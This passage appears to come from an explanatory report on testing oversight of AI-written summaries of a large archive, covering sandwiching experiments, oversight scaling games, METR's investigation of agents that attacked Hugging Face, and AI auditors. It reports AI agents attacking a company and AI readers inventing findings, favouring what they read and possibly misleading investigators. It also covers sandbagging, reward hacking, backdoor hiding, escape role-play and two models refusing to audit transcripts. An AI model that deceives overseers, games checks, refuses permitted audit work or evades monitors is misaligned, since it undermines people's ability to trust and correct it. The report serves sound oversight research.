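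Any test of a procedure should include the score for accepting the AI's verdict without question, because comparing assisted raters only with unassisted ones can make a useless procedure look good. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI. Raters who have not read the archive will rarely outperform the AI on questions of fact.

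Researchers have started to use sandwiching on tasks without an answer key. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a user with little knowledge of software development guides a model as it writes a requirements document, which sets out what a program should do. An expert who took no part in the writing then judges how well the document reflects what the user wanted. This task is closer to summarising an archive than any multiple-choice test is, because the result is a long document whose quality depends on the client's purpose.

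### What a stand-in task leaves out

Sandwiching works only on tasks that somebody can judge. Cotra's argument for relying on it elsewhere is that if a method worked in several fields, and for people at several levels of ability, there would be no particular reason to expect it to fail as soon as a model became slightly better than the best experts. One commenter was less hopeful. He wrote that a business owner who knows no law and a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants have the same problem when they draft a contract, and that people have not found a good solution in centuries.

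For the archive, testing the procedure on collections of several sizes is the equivalent of testing people at several levels of ability. If the procedure agrees with people who read every page of collections of 250, 2,500 and 25,000 pages, a developer has some reason to trust it on a million pages, though that is still 40 times the largest size tested.

Small collections also lack some of the archive's difficulty. Like random samples, they will seldom include a rare decisive page, so a procedure could pass many tests on them even if it would miss such pages. They are better for testing whether it notices common material, such as the residents' complaints.

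The model may also make different mistakes in the real task than in the test. Many of the successful participants in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment noticed that the model contradicted itself. Looking for contradictions would not work on a model that was consistently wrong or competently deceptive. Yin and colleagues, who proposed having experts judge only their own field, warn that a model behaving strategically can give its overseers a false sense of safety. A sandwiching test with an honest model provides little evidence about that case, which is a reason to include the copy trained to favour the ministry.

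### Stronger models and weaker overseers

A procedure that works with one model may stop working with its successor. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied this with four games in which one model tries to defeat another's oversight. In the party game Mafia, villagers try to identify a secret killer. In the others, a judge decides a debate, a reviewer looks for a backdoor hidden in code, and a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario.

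Each model received a rating for each role on the Elo scale used in chess. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer wins 50% of the time against an opponent with the same rating and 9% of the time against one rated 400 points higher. Ratings in a game can rise faster or more slowly than general ability, so Engels and colleagues measured both.

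They then calculated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger in general ability, allowing for a chain in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the backdoors and 9.4% for the escape scenario, and fell further against stronger systems. A chain makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed, and five independent steps that each work 90% of the time will all work only 59% of the time.

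Debate did best because better judges won more often, but better debaters did not. None of the games involved a long source, and people often found the backdoors obvious, so these percentages do not predict how well a rater would do with an archive. They are still a good reason to repeat a test whenever the summarising model changes.

### METR's investigation with AI readers

The closest real case to the million-page task came in the summer of 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack on the company Hugging Face by AI agents run by OpenAI (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had done. Albergotti (2026) wrote in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* that the transcripts were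 as long as about 10,000 novels.

At 100,000 words a novel, that is a billion words, more than three times the length of the archive. One person would need 33 working years to read it. The investigators instead had AI agents do most of the reading and analysis, using about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. By their last visit, the investigators were allowed to process 400 million tokens a minute, enough to run the million-page archive through a model in one minute.

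Reading speed was therefore no longer the main obstacle, but the investigators could not properly check what the AI readers reported. The readers wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which would take more than 20 hours to read. The analysis was often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. An investigator needed a lot of the surrounding context to check even a short extract.

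METR describes two errors that the team did not notice for some time. One AI reader missed a large amount of data when it made a draft figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. A rater has to look for the same two faults, omission and invention, in a summary.

The AI readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whatever they were reading. In one case, a reader gave a misleadingly charitable account of an agent's conduct. When the team asked a second AI reader to review the same conduct, it suggested that the first account might have been too harsh. The second reader was the same model as the first, GPT-5.6 Sol, and had the same bias.

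A ministry's archive makes this error more likely because officials wrote most of the files. They would have described a refusal to pay compensation as prudent and a complaint as unreasonable. An AI reader that adopts their viewpoint will write a summary that favours the ministry, and an AI judge that also adopts it will approve the summary. A developer could test for this by giving the reader two versions of the same events, one in the officials' words and one in the residents', and comparing the summaries.

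The investigators could not rule out that the AI readers had deliberately misled them. They saw no specific case of this, but were not confident they would have noticed one. Ryan Greenblatt, the contractor from Redwood Research, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" and wrote that the readers were about as capable as the agents they were studying.

Albergotti concludes that using AI to oversee AI was tried and fell short. METR's own assessment is more mixed. Better prompts fixed some of the problems, and the team could not have done the investigation in the time available without AI. But the team thought that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI readers' errors. It is also less confident in these findings than in those about simpler incidents that people could investigate by hand.

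### AI auditors and rare faults

METR could not say how often its AI readers were wrong, because nobody had a correct reading of the 1,300 transcripts. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) therefore tested AI auditors on an older METR collection of agent transcripts that people had labelled. The auditors looked for reward hacking (cheating on a task's scoring) and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly to hide an ability).

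An auditor can catch more bad transcripts by flagging more transcripts overall, so Hall and Thompson compared auditors at the same false-positive rate, with each wrongly flagging 5% of good transcripts. At that rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. In most of the sandbagging cases, researchers had told a model to sabotage its task and then deleted the instruction from its recorded reasoning, so the 80% figure may not hold for a model that sandbags without being told to. Two of the newer models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to audit the transcripts with the original prompt.

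These rates sound good until the fault is rare. Suppose an auditor with the sandbagging figures examines 100,000 transcripts, of which 1% are bad:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bad transcripts | 800 | 200 |
| 99,000 good transcripts | 4,950 | 94,050 |

Only 800 of the 5,750 alarms (14%) are real, and another 200 bad transcripts raise no alarm. The auditor still saves a great deal of work. If the 100,000 items were claims in archive summaries, checking only the alarms at 5.4 minutes each would take about 520 hours, compared with 9,000 hours for all the claims. But someone who has to find every false accusation against an official can't accept 200 misses.

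Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not yet good enough where it is important to catch nearly every case. The estimate doesn't require anyone to know which alarms are real:

share of bad cases = (alarm rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In the example, this is (5.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 1%. When the fault is rare, a small error in the false-positive rate can greatly change the estimate. If the auditor's false-positive rate on these transcripts were really 5.5%, only 0.3% of them would be bad, and the developer's estimate would be three times too high. For a fault that affects 20% of transcripts, the same error would change the estimate by only half a percentage point.

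A developer who uses an AI auditor on archive summaries should therefore measure its error rates on those summaries, using the same random human checks that an AI judge needs. Error rates measured on another kind of text may be wrong by more than half a point.

### Testing what the people responsible understand

An investigator who signs a report written by AI readers may not know whether it is right. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose testing the person's comprehension. They focus on AI companies, where AI now writes most of the new code, and argue that the volume of AI output may overwhelm human oversight long before any of it becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

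In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of work, study it, and question the people responsible for it in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, similar to a doctoral oral exam. Those being questioned may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer. Between them, they must explain how the work was designed, what choices they made and why, and how they reached their findings. If they fail, they must stop developing the work, and the company may not release anything that depends on it until they have fixed the failure.

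The auditors need to examine only a sample. If the people responsible would fail on 25% of the work, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of including a failure. If they would fail on 5%, the auditors need 90 audits for the same chance.

Nobody has shown that these audits work, and they measure understanding rather than accuracy. A rater could clearly explain why a summary leaves out the complaints and still be wrong because the AI critic never showed them any. But an audit would expose a rater who accepted everything the critic reported, and raters with AI help often make this mistake. An auditor could ask why the quarrel over office space got half a page, which files the model never opened, and what evidence would have changed the rater's mind. Bodkin and colleagues also expect people to check more carefully if they know they may have to explain their work, and cite a 1996 experiment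 in which people who felt accountable for decisions checked more carefully.

The paper also states that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. The published record supports this for debate and recursive reward modelling, where the work consists of proposals and experiments. The evidence is less clear for AI critics. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was beginning to integrate models like CriticGPT into its RLHF labelling, but this announced a plan and did not document routine use. The paper's statement also depends on a narrow definition of "scalable oversight". A broad one would include Constitutional AI, in which a model's judgements replace human ratings of harmfulness. Companies also don't publish everything about their training, so they may use undocumented methods.

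### A test plan for the million-page task

A developer can combine these tests, starting with the ones that are cheap enough to fail often.

1. Before anyone sees a result, the client writes down what the summary is for, which errors would make it unusable, and what scores the procedure has to reach. One requirement should be that it beats accepting the AI judge's verdict.

2. The developer collects government records in sets of 250, 2,500 and 25,000 pages. Some people read a set completely and judge summaries of it. Other raters judge the same summaries with the procedure, without reading the set. A third group works unaided for the same number of hours. All three should work during the same weeks, because raters' performance can change over time, which is why Jain and colleagues ran their unassisted group again alongside the assisted ones. Reading a set once takes about 5, 52 or 521 hours.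 Twenty small sets, ten medium ones and one large one would take about 1,150 hours, or $23,000 at $20 an hour. A second reader for each set would double that, and would show how often careful readers disagree.

3. The developer checks that the test is large enough to show a useful difference. If raters are right on 75 of 100 independent verdicts, the margin of error is about 8.5 points either way, too wide to detect the gap of four points that Recchia and colleagues found. With 400 verdicts it is about 4 points. Verdicts on single claims are the cheapest way to reach such numbers, though claims from the same set are not fully independent.

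4. Because small sets rarely contain decisive pages, the developer plants some, including some written by people, both in the sets and in copies of the full archive.

5. Raters then judge summaries from the normal model and from a copy trained to favour the ministry, without knowing which is which. The developer counts how often they object to the biased copy and how often they make the same objection to the normal one.

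6. On the real archive, people check random samples of the claims, of the pages that the model set aside, and of the AI judge's verdicts. An independent examiner questions the people who will approve the summary.

7. The developer repeats the second, fourth and fifth steps with new material whenever the summarising model, the critic or the judge changes, and after each round of training on the procedure's verdicts.

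A procedure that fails on 250 pages needs no further testing. If it works on 2,500 pages but not on 25,000, the developer can train a model on its verdicts about collections of 2,500 pages. But the developer should not use its verdicts on the whole archive as a training reward, and anyone should open the cited files before acting on the summary.
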